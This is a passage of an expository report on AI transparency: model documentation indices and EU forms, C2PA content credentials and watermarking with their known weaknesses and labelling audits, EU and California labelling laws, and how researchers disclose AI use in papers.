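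Neither study isolates the effect of the sections that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, those on limitations and intended uses. The experiment added whole cards, and Wu and colleagues did not measure those sections. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether such sections work. If a hospital decides not to download a model because its card warns that it makes too many mistakes on medical text, the warning has worked, but the download count is lower.

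### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much each company discloses, instead of assessing individual model cards. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Its authors, mostly academics at Stanford, Princeton and other US universities, score each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering how the company built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. One indicator is whether the company discloses the amount of computing used in training. Companies can respond to their scores before publication.

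| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers relied on information companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked each company for a report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Companies evidently had no strong reason to withhold some of this information in 2023, since they released it when a university asked.

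The average fell in 2025 partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49.

There was also a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2, so new indicators seem unlikely to explain all of the larger drops. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. The researchers had to compile the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that write their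 own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures cooperation.

Public embarrassment seems to have a limited effect on these companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. Customers may have more influence. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before signing a contract. Even so, IBM's score of 95 is so far above the rest that its own priorities probably matter more than any pressure it shares with competitors.

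### The EU's Model Documentation Form

According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 index helped shape the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The act requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information about them to companies that build them into products. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers comply, and the code includes a template called the Model Documentation Form.

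The form includes much of the same information as a model card, such as the model's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. It also includes the computing power and energy used in training. For each item, the form specifies whether the EU's AI Office, national regulators or companies building on the model may receive it. A provider does not have to publish the completed form, and the authorities see their parts only if they ask.

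The duty to document new models took effect in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can decline to sign the code, but must then show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

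Outsiders don't see the forms that providers fill in, so the evidence on how well they fill them in is indirect. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models against 21 documentation criteria based on the act. The average was 64 per cent of the available points. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the act in mind, scored highest at 90 per cent, while a smaller model from the same developers scored 76 per cent. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But the code was only a few months old, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

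The form will not apply to most models on Hugging Face. The act exempts free and open-source models from these documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and usage information. Model cards already cover architecture and basic use fairly well, so the exemption gives developers little new reason to write about limitations.

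## Content Credentials (C2PA): signed records of how media were made

Content Credentials are records, stored inside picture, video and sound files, of where the file came from and what people have done to it. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the standard, and many people call the format C2PA. A person has to write a model card, but a camera, editing program or image generator can produce a Content Credential automatically. However, the record is often lost before anyone looks at the picture.

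Microsoft built the first prototype in 2019 and helped found C2PA in 2021, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. The original aim was to let people confirm that a news photograph or video had reached them unaltered. As image generators improved, C2PA's members also began using the format to mark pictures as AI-made, which has proved harder.

### How software writes and checks a record

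Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station. Along with the picture, the generator writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about the file. In simplified form, it might read:

```
Software:             Example Image Generator 4
Action:               created
Digital source type:  trained algorithmic media
Time:                 2026-11-03 14:05 UTC
Hash of the picture:  9f2c71...
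Signer:               Example AI Ltd
```

"Trained algorithmic media" is the standard term for the output of an AI model. The hash is a short code that the generator calculates from the picture's data, and changing even one pixel would change it. The generator signs the manifest with a secret key and adds a certificate that identifies the key's owner. If someone without the key changes a claim, the signature becomes invalid, and if they move the manifest to another picture, the hash won't match.

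*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how a platform that receives the file can check it in three steps. The platform looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers, and recalculates the hash to see whether it matches. If the file passes, neither the picture nor the claims have changed since Example AI Ltd signed them, and the platform can label the picture as AI-made. The platform still has to trust that the company's claims were true when it signed them.

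If somebody opens the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor writes a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. A file that has passed through several such programs can carry its whole history.

### Where the record gets lost

Before another person sees a label on the picture of the station, five things have to go right:

1. The generator has to write a record. In October 2025 the version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither a Content Credential nor a visible watermark, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).
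2. The record has to survive saving and editing. A screenshot copies the pixels and leaves the record behind. An editor without C2PA support may drop the record, or change the picture so that the hash no longer matches. Anyone who wants to deceive people can simply delete it.
3. The record has to survive the upload. Platforms usually compress pictures into smaller files, and most discard the record as they do so. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) reports that this happens even to a photograph that a Leica camera signed when taking it. A platform that kept the old record would still have a mismatched hash after compression, so it needs to check the file first and sign a new record afterwards.
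4. The platform has to understand the record, including the version of the format that the generator used.
5. The platform has to show people what it read. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

If each of the five steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 33 per cent of pictures would end up with a label ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), even though each company could truthfully report that its own part usually worked.

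### Simpler fields and hidden watermarks

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, has a much simpler format. Its Digital Source Type field holds one term from a fixed list and is stored in the same metadata as a photograph's caption. The manifest above uses a term from that list, so both formats can record the same fact. But the IPTC field is unsigned, and anyone with a free metadata editor can change it.

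With a watermark such as Google's SynthID, the generator slightly changes the image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. The pattern can survive compression, but it usually holds little more than an identification number. If that number links to a copy of the manifest stored online, a platform can recover a record that an earlier upload removed.

Companies can also keep a fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture's general appearance, and look for similar codes later. The methods compare as follows:

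| Method | Survives a platform that strips metadata | Hard to forge | What it can tell a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed C2PA record | No | Yes, while the keys are safe | Signer, tools and edits |
| IPTC field | No | No | Type of source |
| Hidden watermark | Usually | No | An ID, or that a certain company's AI made the picture |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Yes | That the picture resembles one in a database |

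Young and colleagues examined what happens when a checking tool uses a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint together. Allowing for attacks and errors, they found 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file has a valid record that matches it or a watermark leads to a stored record that matches it. They recommend that public tools show only these results by default and leave weaker signals, including fingerprints, to investigators.

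Under that rule, if one platform compresses the picture of the station and somebody reposts it elsewhere, the second platform would have no high-confidence result to show, because the hash will not match even though the watermark may be intact. This strictness seems right for a claim that a photograph is real. For a warning that a picture may be AI-made, a platform might reasonably accept more errors to catch more AI-made pictures.

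Detectors have become easier for the public to use. When The Washington Post ran its test, neither Google nor OpenAI offered the public a detector for its hidden marks. The next month Google let users of its Gemini app upload a picture and ask whether it had a SynthID mark. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID and a public checking tool alongside Content Credentials (*OpenAI pushes content credentials further into generated media*, 2026). Public detectors also help forgers, who can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues suggest using several watermarks or separate keys to limit this.

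### What the labelling audits found

Washington Post reporters made one video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube added a disclosure, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said users must have access to information about how content was made.

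That same month Indicator published a larger test of how often platforms label AI content, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*. Over three weeks its reporters published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

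Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different material.

These tests were easy for the platforms. The reporters used well-known generators and were not trying to hide anything, and all five platforms had promised to label AI content. Someone posting a deceptive picture would probably remove the record first or use a generator that doesn't write one. The audits therefore measure how well the system handles honest disclosure, and in March the best platforms still missed one item in three.

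When TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had, by its own count, labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators added. C2PA gave no figure for all the AI-generated content on TikTok, so TikTok could still have missed about twice as many pieces as it labelled, as Indicator found in its small sample.

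Platforms have mixed incentives to display labels more reliably. A platform can lose engagement by identifying AI videos, as in the model by Wu, Zhang and Mehra. That may not explain any particular failure here, but it gives platforms little commercial reason to fix the code that should display labels.

### What two formats cost

LinkedIn and Pinterest both labelled 67 per cent of the pictures in March, but they missed different ones. IPTC compared the results with how each generator marks its files. OpenAI and Google write C2PA records, although they use different versions of the specification. Meta's generator writes the IPTC field, even though Meta is on C2PA's steering committee.

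| Platform | OpenAI (C2PA) | Google (C2PA, more complex) | Meta AI (IPTC field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Read | Missed |
| Pinterest | Read | Missed | Read |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Sometimes read |

YouTube also labelled everything from OpenAI and, like TikTok, missed Meta's images. If Indicator posted similar numbers of items from each company, a platform that could read two of the three kinds of mark would label about 67 per cent of them. LinkedIn and Pinterest could each probably have labelled nearly everything by also reading the marks that the other read.

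Software bills of materials (SBOMs) also come in two main formats, but a buyer who wants to know what is in a program has a reason to handle both. A platform, by contrast, can choose not to read one format of media labels, and its users won't know that a label is missing.

IPTC advises every generator to write both the C2PA record and the IPTC field. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own field, but its advice takes little effort to follow. Following it would have fixed both gaps, since Pinterest could have read the simpler IPTC field in Google's images and LinkedIn could have read the C2PA record in Meta's.

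Young and colleagues would object to platforms treating the two formats alike. Someone could write "AI-generated" in the unsigned field of a genuine photograph to discredit it, or change unsigned dates to make a picture of an old disaster seem recent. Displaying signed and unsigned information differently would be a sensible compromise, provided people notice the difference.

### Phones that sign only AI edits

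Camera makers adopted the format early. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, followed by Sony and Fujifilm in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. Google announced support on its Pixel 10 phones in September 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*). C2PA had opened a conformance programme that June. The programme certifies cameras, software and the companies that issue certificates, and publishes a list of approved products.

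Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached a Content Credential to a picture only if the owner had edited it with AI. PetaPixel called this backwards, because it is much easier to prove that a photograph is real than that a picture is fake.

Suppose a picture editor receives 100 pictures from Samsung phones, which attach records only to pictures edited with AI. Ninety are ordinary photographs, so they have no record. If the owners of the ten AI-edited pictures delete their records, the editor can't tell those pictures from the rest. If the phones signed every picture, the ten with deleted records would stand out. Deleting a record helps hide AI editing only when ordinary photographs don't have records either, just as an unsigned email from Alice is suspicious only if she normally signs.

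Even if every photograph were signed, most honest pictures would still reach viewers without a record, because platforms remove the records. Camera makers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for news publications to adopt the format, and the publications were waiting for the cameras. DNSSEC had the same problem. Adoption is also difficult for newsrooms because the standard affects every step between taking a picture and publishing it. Journalists and technologists at a June 2026 event said that it was hard to implement, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*.

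If most honest photographs had records, people whose photographs lacked them could suffer. Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the absence of a record can itself lower trust. A witness to a massacre may have no record for her photograph because her phone is old, or because she had good reason to remove anything that could identify her.

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a related example from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker installs C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require the format, and she enters her name, email address and country during installation. She later wants to leak footage anonymously, but the records in her files might identify her. C2PA does not require a record to name the creator, so software could be designed to avoid this, but users have to know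 what their tools are recording.

### How secure are the signatures?

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., April 2026), written mostly by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, makes the strongest technical criticism of C2PA. It analyses the specification, several checking tools and the conformance programme, and concludes that C2PA fails to meet even its own two security goals, which are to detect changes to the claims and to the protected parts of the file.

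In their clearest example, Adam Horshack demonstrated a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made checking tools reject the signature. Months later, Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

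Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a file without a checking tool noticing.
- The Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the protected part of the file, an option C2PA provides so that people can remove such data later. Someone else can insert a false location, and a checking tool will display it.
- Records can become unverifiable as certificates expire. A file from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.
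- The conformance programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code.

Expiry dates suit security.txt files because contacts change. They are less suited to Content Credentials, which record past events. An archive or court may need to verify, many years later, that a camera took a certain picture in 2025.

Krawetz has an interest in the matter because he created a rival format, SEAL, as Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record* notes. But the team's examples name specific products, and C2PA seems to have taken some of the criticism seriously. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the team's suggestions, though version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. One member of the team works at the US National Security Agency, which had earlier backed C2PA's format in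 its guidance sheet *Content Credentials*.

How much these flaws matter depends on what the record is for. A forger who wants to hide that a picture is AI-made can delete the record without exploiting the flaws. Passing off an AI picture as a news photograph requires a trusted camera's signature, which the Nikon case suggests a forger can sometimes get. Young and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cameras. They consider high confidence impossible when an ordinary offline device signs the file, and want manufacturers to keep the keys in secure hardware. Jenks co-wrote the report, so C2PA's critics and its former chair largely agree on this point.

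Young and colleagues also describe attacks in which every signature is valid. In one, someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant corner of a genuine photograph of an embarrassing event, then posts the result. The record correctly shows that AI changed the picture, but if a platform reduces this to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole event as fake. Even without an attacker, viewers could dismiss the street scene from which the photographer removed a lamp post. Showing viewers which part changed, with a small copy of the original, would help in both cases, but it needs more room than a one-word label in a crowded feed.

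Supporters of the format acknowledge its limits. Ibrahim (2026), who works for Truepic, a company that sells authentication technology, accepts in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that authentication is no "silver bullet". He argues, however, that checking a picture's origin at capture gives insurers and armies a firmer basis for decisions that AI systems now influence. Jessica Young, the Microsoft report's lead author, says in the company's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* that nobody can prevent every attack or stop every platform from removing records, so the task is to show the most reliable signals and back them up with other methods. Both defences are reasonable, but neither deals with the finding that two approved checkers can disagree about the same file.

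*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, published by the policy research organisation RAND, also warns against overselling the technology. Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance* cites it to make the point that a record of where content came from doesn't establish that the content is accurate. The Microsoft report similarly warns against relying too much on these methods.

### The EU and California laws

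Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fines are the same as for the act's rules on model documentation.

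The law does not require C2PA or any other particular format. A voluntary code of practice, published in final form on 10 June, gives companies an approved way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply another way, as with the code for general-purpose models.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, TikTok, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. The marking duty applies to providers of generative AI systems in the EU whether or not they sign, so a company that has not signed is not necessarily breaking the law.

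Article 50 does not directly fix the losses that the audits found, because its duties fall on those who make or use AI systems. A platform that removes the record from a stranger's picture is doing neither. California's AI Transparency Act goes further along the picture's route, in stages that Young and colleagues set out:

| From | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Large providers of generative AI | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool |
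| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

The platform duty would make it illegal to remove the record, as all eight platforms did with The Washington Post's video, at least where keeping it is technically feasible. The duty could also encourage platforms to display information that is easy to fake. The law covers data that follows any widely adopted specification from an established standards body, and Young and colleagues worry that this would include unsigned IPTC fields.

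They also object to the requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Novices can already remove visible watermarks, and skilled attackers can remove the best hidden ones. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* (Katz, 2026) nevertheless defends the European and Californian laws as people's best chance of telling what is real. Katz works for Encypher, which sells provenance technology.

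### Did the laws change the defaults?

Adobe is a good test case because it helped found C2PA in 2021 and had years to attach records to all its customers' AI content. Some of its products, such as the web version of its image generator Firefly, did so. Many of the applications it sells to marketing departments did not until August 2026, when the European and Californian duties began.

Adobe then began attaching C2PA records automatically to AI-generated and AI-edited content across its products. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026), which covers its applications for business customers, states that those customers cannot turn this off because of new transparency laws. The timing and Adobe's explanation make it fairly clear that the law changed the default, and that voluntary membership of C2PA had not been enough to change it, even though Adobe co-founded the group.

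Masnick also attributes Anthropic's addition of watermarks to AI-written text in August to the EU's rules. The evidence is less clear for other companies. OpenAI announced its new marks and checking tool in May, when the start dates of both duties were known but neither had begun. Google put Content Credentials on its phones more than two years before California's duty for device makers. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's audits also improved between October and March, but bad publicity may have contributed as much as the approaching laws.

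Adobe's change does not solve two of the earlier problems. The automatic records cover only AI content, as on Samsung's phones, so a picture without a record could be an ordinary photograph or an AI image whose record somebody removed. Adobe also cannot control what happens to a file after it leaves its software. An advertising agency that would rather not disclose its use of AI can no longer switch the record off, but few viewers will see the record while platforms discard it. More viewers could see it once California's platform duty begins in January, which may give the agency a stronger reason to remove the record before posting the file.

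## Statements of AI use in research papers

Many journals and conferences require researchers to disclose how they used AI in a paper. Adobe's software now attaches a record to AI images automatically, but researchers have to write their own statements, and editors can do little to check them. Measured disclosure rates range from well under 1 per cent in some journals to nearly two-thirds at one large conference. Much of the difference seems to come from how researchers are asked.

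### What journals and conferences ask for

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which set ethical standards for journals, decided that an AI system cannot be an author and that researchers must declare their use of one. Most large publishers took the same position. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) collected the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. It found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

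Journals most often ask for the statement in the methods section. Some ask for it just before the references or in the acknowledgements, and a few ask for it only on the submission form or in the cover letter, where readers of the published paper won't see it.

In computer science, where conferences matter as much as journals, the rules are less common and vaguer. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, checked 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy, 29 of which borrowed heavily from the policies of four professional societies, AAAI, ACL, ACM and IEEE. AAAI and IEEE tell authors to disclose any use of generative AI. ACL and ACM are more specific about which uses to disclose, but none of the four says what details to give. ACM's sample statement says that ChatGPT generated parts of the work, and lists text,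 tables, graphs, code, data and citations, followed by "etc." A reader of that statement couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had tidied a table or invented the data in it.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has gone further for 2027. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a separate section in every paper and asks for some of the same information on the submission form. Authors must disclose tasks such as generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses and helping to write proofs. For others, such as editing for readability or finding literature, ICLR only recommends disclosure. The two lists still overlap in places. Disclosure is required for "implement methods" but only recommended for "create or edit software code", although implementing a machine-learning method usually means writing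 code.

### 76 disclosures in 75,172 papers

He and Bu also examined whether the policies had any effect. They estimated how much AI-assisted writing appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method finds the proportion of AI text that would best explain the mix of words in a large group of abstracts. The estimated proportion rose steeply from 2023 and grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

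The paper's title calls this a failure, but nearly all of the policies allow authors to use AI as long as they disclose it. AI-assisted writing could therefore have grown equally fast in both groups even if every author had complied.

Counting disclosures is a better test, and the result is worse. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1 per cent, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70 per cent of all the journals had one, so there is no sign that the policies prompted the disclosures, although 76 papers are too few to be sure.

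For early 2025, He and Bu estimate that 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. They divided the estimated proportion of AI content, which must have been about 17 per cent, by the disclosure rate. The 17 per cent describes the whole group, so nobody can use it to identify individual papers with undisclosed AI use. The method also can't distinguish AI drafting from AI polishing, so journals may not have expected a statement for some of the 40.

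The 0.1 per cent is probably too low as well. He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed those in a separate section before the references, where many journals ask for them. Open-access papers are overrepresented because they were easier to download. Many policies may also have been too new to affect papers submitted months earlier, and He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its rule.

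### Newer counts

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, dealt with two of these problems by sampling 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals, and searching everything except the reference lists. No article published before 2023 had a statement of AI use. The share with one reached 1.1 per cent in 2024 and 3.7 per cent in 2025.

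Most of the statements came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration about generative AI in the manuscript. In 2025, 7.0 per cent of Elsevier's articles had a statement, compared with 2.2 per cent at MDPI, 1.4 per cent at both IEEE and Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Cokyasar concludes that the percentages depend largely on where publishers ask authors to declare AI use, which would also explain He and Bu's lower figure, since their sample contained fewer subscription articles.

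Other fields have higher rates:

| Papers | Date | With a statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked journals, all fields | Early 2025 | 0.43 |
| Engineering journals | 2025 | 3.7 |
| Economics working papers | July–October 2026 | About 20 |
| Accepted papers at EMNLP, a language-processing conference | 2025 | 40 |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64 |

Mohapatra and Pruthi, who counted the conference statements, note that ICLR encouraged a separate disclosure section, while EMNLP let authors disclose in the text or on a checklist. ICLR also warned that it could reject papers for undisclosed use. The comparison is rough, because EMNLP's figure covers only accepted papers from an earlier conference, and computer scientists probably use AI more than most researchers. But it fits the pattern at Elsevier, where a designated place for the statement coincided with many more statements.

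Comparing disclosures with an AI detector's results doesn't show how many authors are hiding their AI use. In the economics papers, *AI and the research assistant* found that only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed any use. But only one in seven of the papers that disclosed use had AI-like prose, since most of their authors had used AI for tasks such as coding and data work. In medicine, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open*, which requires disclosure. The detector flagged 11.2 per cent of the articles from March 2025. Few authors had disclosed any use, but the detector missed 60 per cent of the articles whose authors had.

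### Vague statements and silence

Authors who disclose AI use tend to mention the least controversial uses. At ICLR 2026, 96.5 per cent of disclosure statements mentioned editing the text and 2.1 per cent mentioned synthetic data. When Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which uses most needed disclosing, synthetic data came first and editing came near the bottom. Statements mention editing more often partly because far more people use AI to edit than to make data.

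Other statements seem to be written only to satisfy the rule. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. According to the statement, which an AI detector classified as AI-generated, the language model played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments.

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) studied a form that guides people through writing a disclosure statement. Authors interviewed for the study often described disclosure as an honour system. They weren't sure which uses counted and wanted a clear threshold. Several preferred to describe their use in abstract terms, or to mention it only if it was substantial, because they worried about how readers would react.

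Authors have some reason to worry about disclosing AI use. Reviewers know roughly how to read a declaration of competing interests, but *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) points out that they have no shared convention for reading a statement about AI. One reviewer may ignore it and another may take it as a sign of laziness. A statement can also reveal things about the author. Someone who discloses AI translation, as ICLR's 2027 policy requires, probably isn't a native speaker of English. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such statements from reviewers to avoid prejudice.

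### How large is the disclosure penalty?

The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises the results. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20 per cent less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked it, did not remove the penalty, and neither did the judging person's familiarity with AI. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

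In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a smaller follow-up that Schilke and Reimann published in 2026, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. People who knew he had used ChatGPT found his way of working less typical, and then judged him less committed and less authentic.

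If the penalty arises because using AI seems unusual, it should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, as Schilke and Reimann expect. AI use may already be nearly ordinary among researchers. In a Wiley survey from August 2025 that Cokyasar cites, 84 per cent of 2,430 researchers used AI tools in their work. People also particularly want a human to have made the effort of writing a dismissal letter, so the result may not apply to a methods section.

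There is evidence of a penalty in research too, though it comes from the general public. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway with 402 Americans. Participants thought it less acceptable for a scientist to delegate part of a project to a language model than to a PhD student, and expected the work to be less accurate. They weren't told whether the scientist had checked the model's output.

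Studies closer to peer review find less of a penalty:

- Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise three versions of research abstracts: the original, one that a language model had edited and one that it had written from the full paper. Readers rated the edited version highest and the fully generated one lowest. According to a later summary by Leysen and colleagues, readers who knew which version was which rated all three higher than readers who had to guess. But being asked to guess probably made people suspicious, so the comparison flatters disclosure.
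- In a simulated peer review, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that whether an abstract came from AI had no significant effect on reviewers' decisions. This tests the text, and an author could still lose marks for admitting where it came from.
- Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, one line or a full paragraph. One line left trust about the same, while the paragraph lowered both trust and willingness to subscribe, even though it promised that a human had reviewed the article. About two-thirds of the readers nevertheless said they preferred the detailed version.

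AI systems increasingly help to review papers, so authors may also have to consider how AI reviewers respond to their statements. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement of AI use, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI models. Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with stating that the authors had used no AI. All six models gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed its work. In a simulated conference with a single AI reviewer, the significant penalties for the agent statement caused an additional 8 to 18 per cent of accepted papers to be rejected.

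The agent statement in that test was blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "assisted" with experiments, whether it did a little of the work or most of it. This and the result on detailed news disclosures suggest that authors may do better by being vague than by being precise. The evidence also points to a small penalty for disclosing that AI edited the language and a larger one for disclosing that it did the research itself. But Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has changed only the statement and measured how *human* reviewers respond.

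### What would change an author's decision?

Suppose an author used AI to polish her prose and interpret her results, and her journal asks for a statement but checks nothing. In invented units, disclosing takes effort worth 1, loses her 4 in reviewers' esteem and brings a benefit of 0.5, for a net loss of 4.5. If she stayed silent and someone found out, she would lose 100. Disclosing therefore leaves her better off only if the chance of exposure is above 4.5 per cent.

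At most venues, the chance of being caught is probably far lower. ICLR promised to reject any paper for its 2026 conference that made extensive undisclosed use of AI, but even ICLR used detectors only to choose papers for a closer look. It acted only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. This protects honest authors from false accusations, but it mostly catches careless ones, so an author who checks her references can fairly safely leave her AI use undisclosed.

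A standard wording would save her some effort, but even if the effort fell to zero, the threshold would drop only to 3.5 per cent. The wording matters more for what readers learn. In ICLR's 2027 template, which closely follows one that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed, authors list the required tasks they used AI for and those they didn't. That makes it harder to stay vague by writing "assisted", though authors can still copy a template without thinking, as 95 did with the statement for the 2026 conference.

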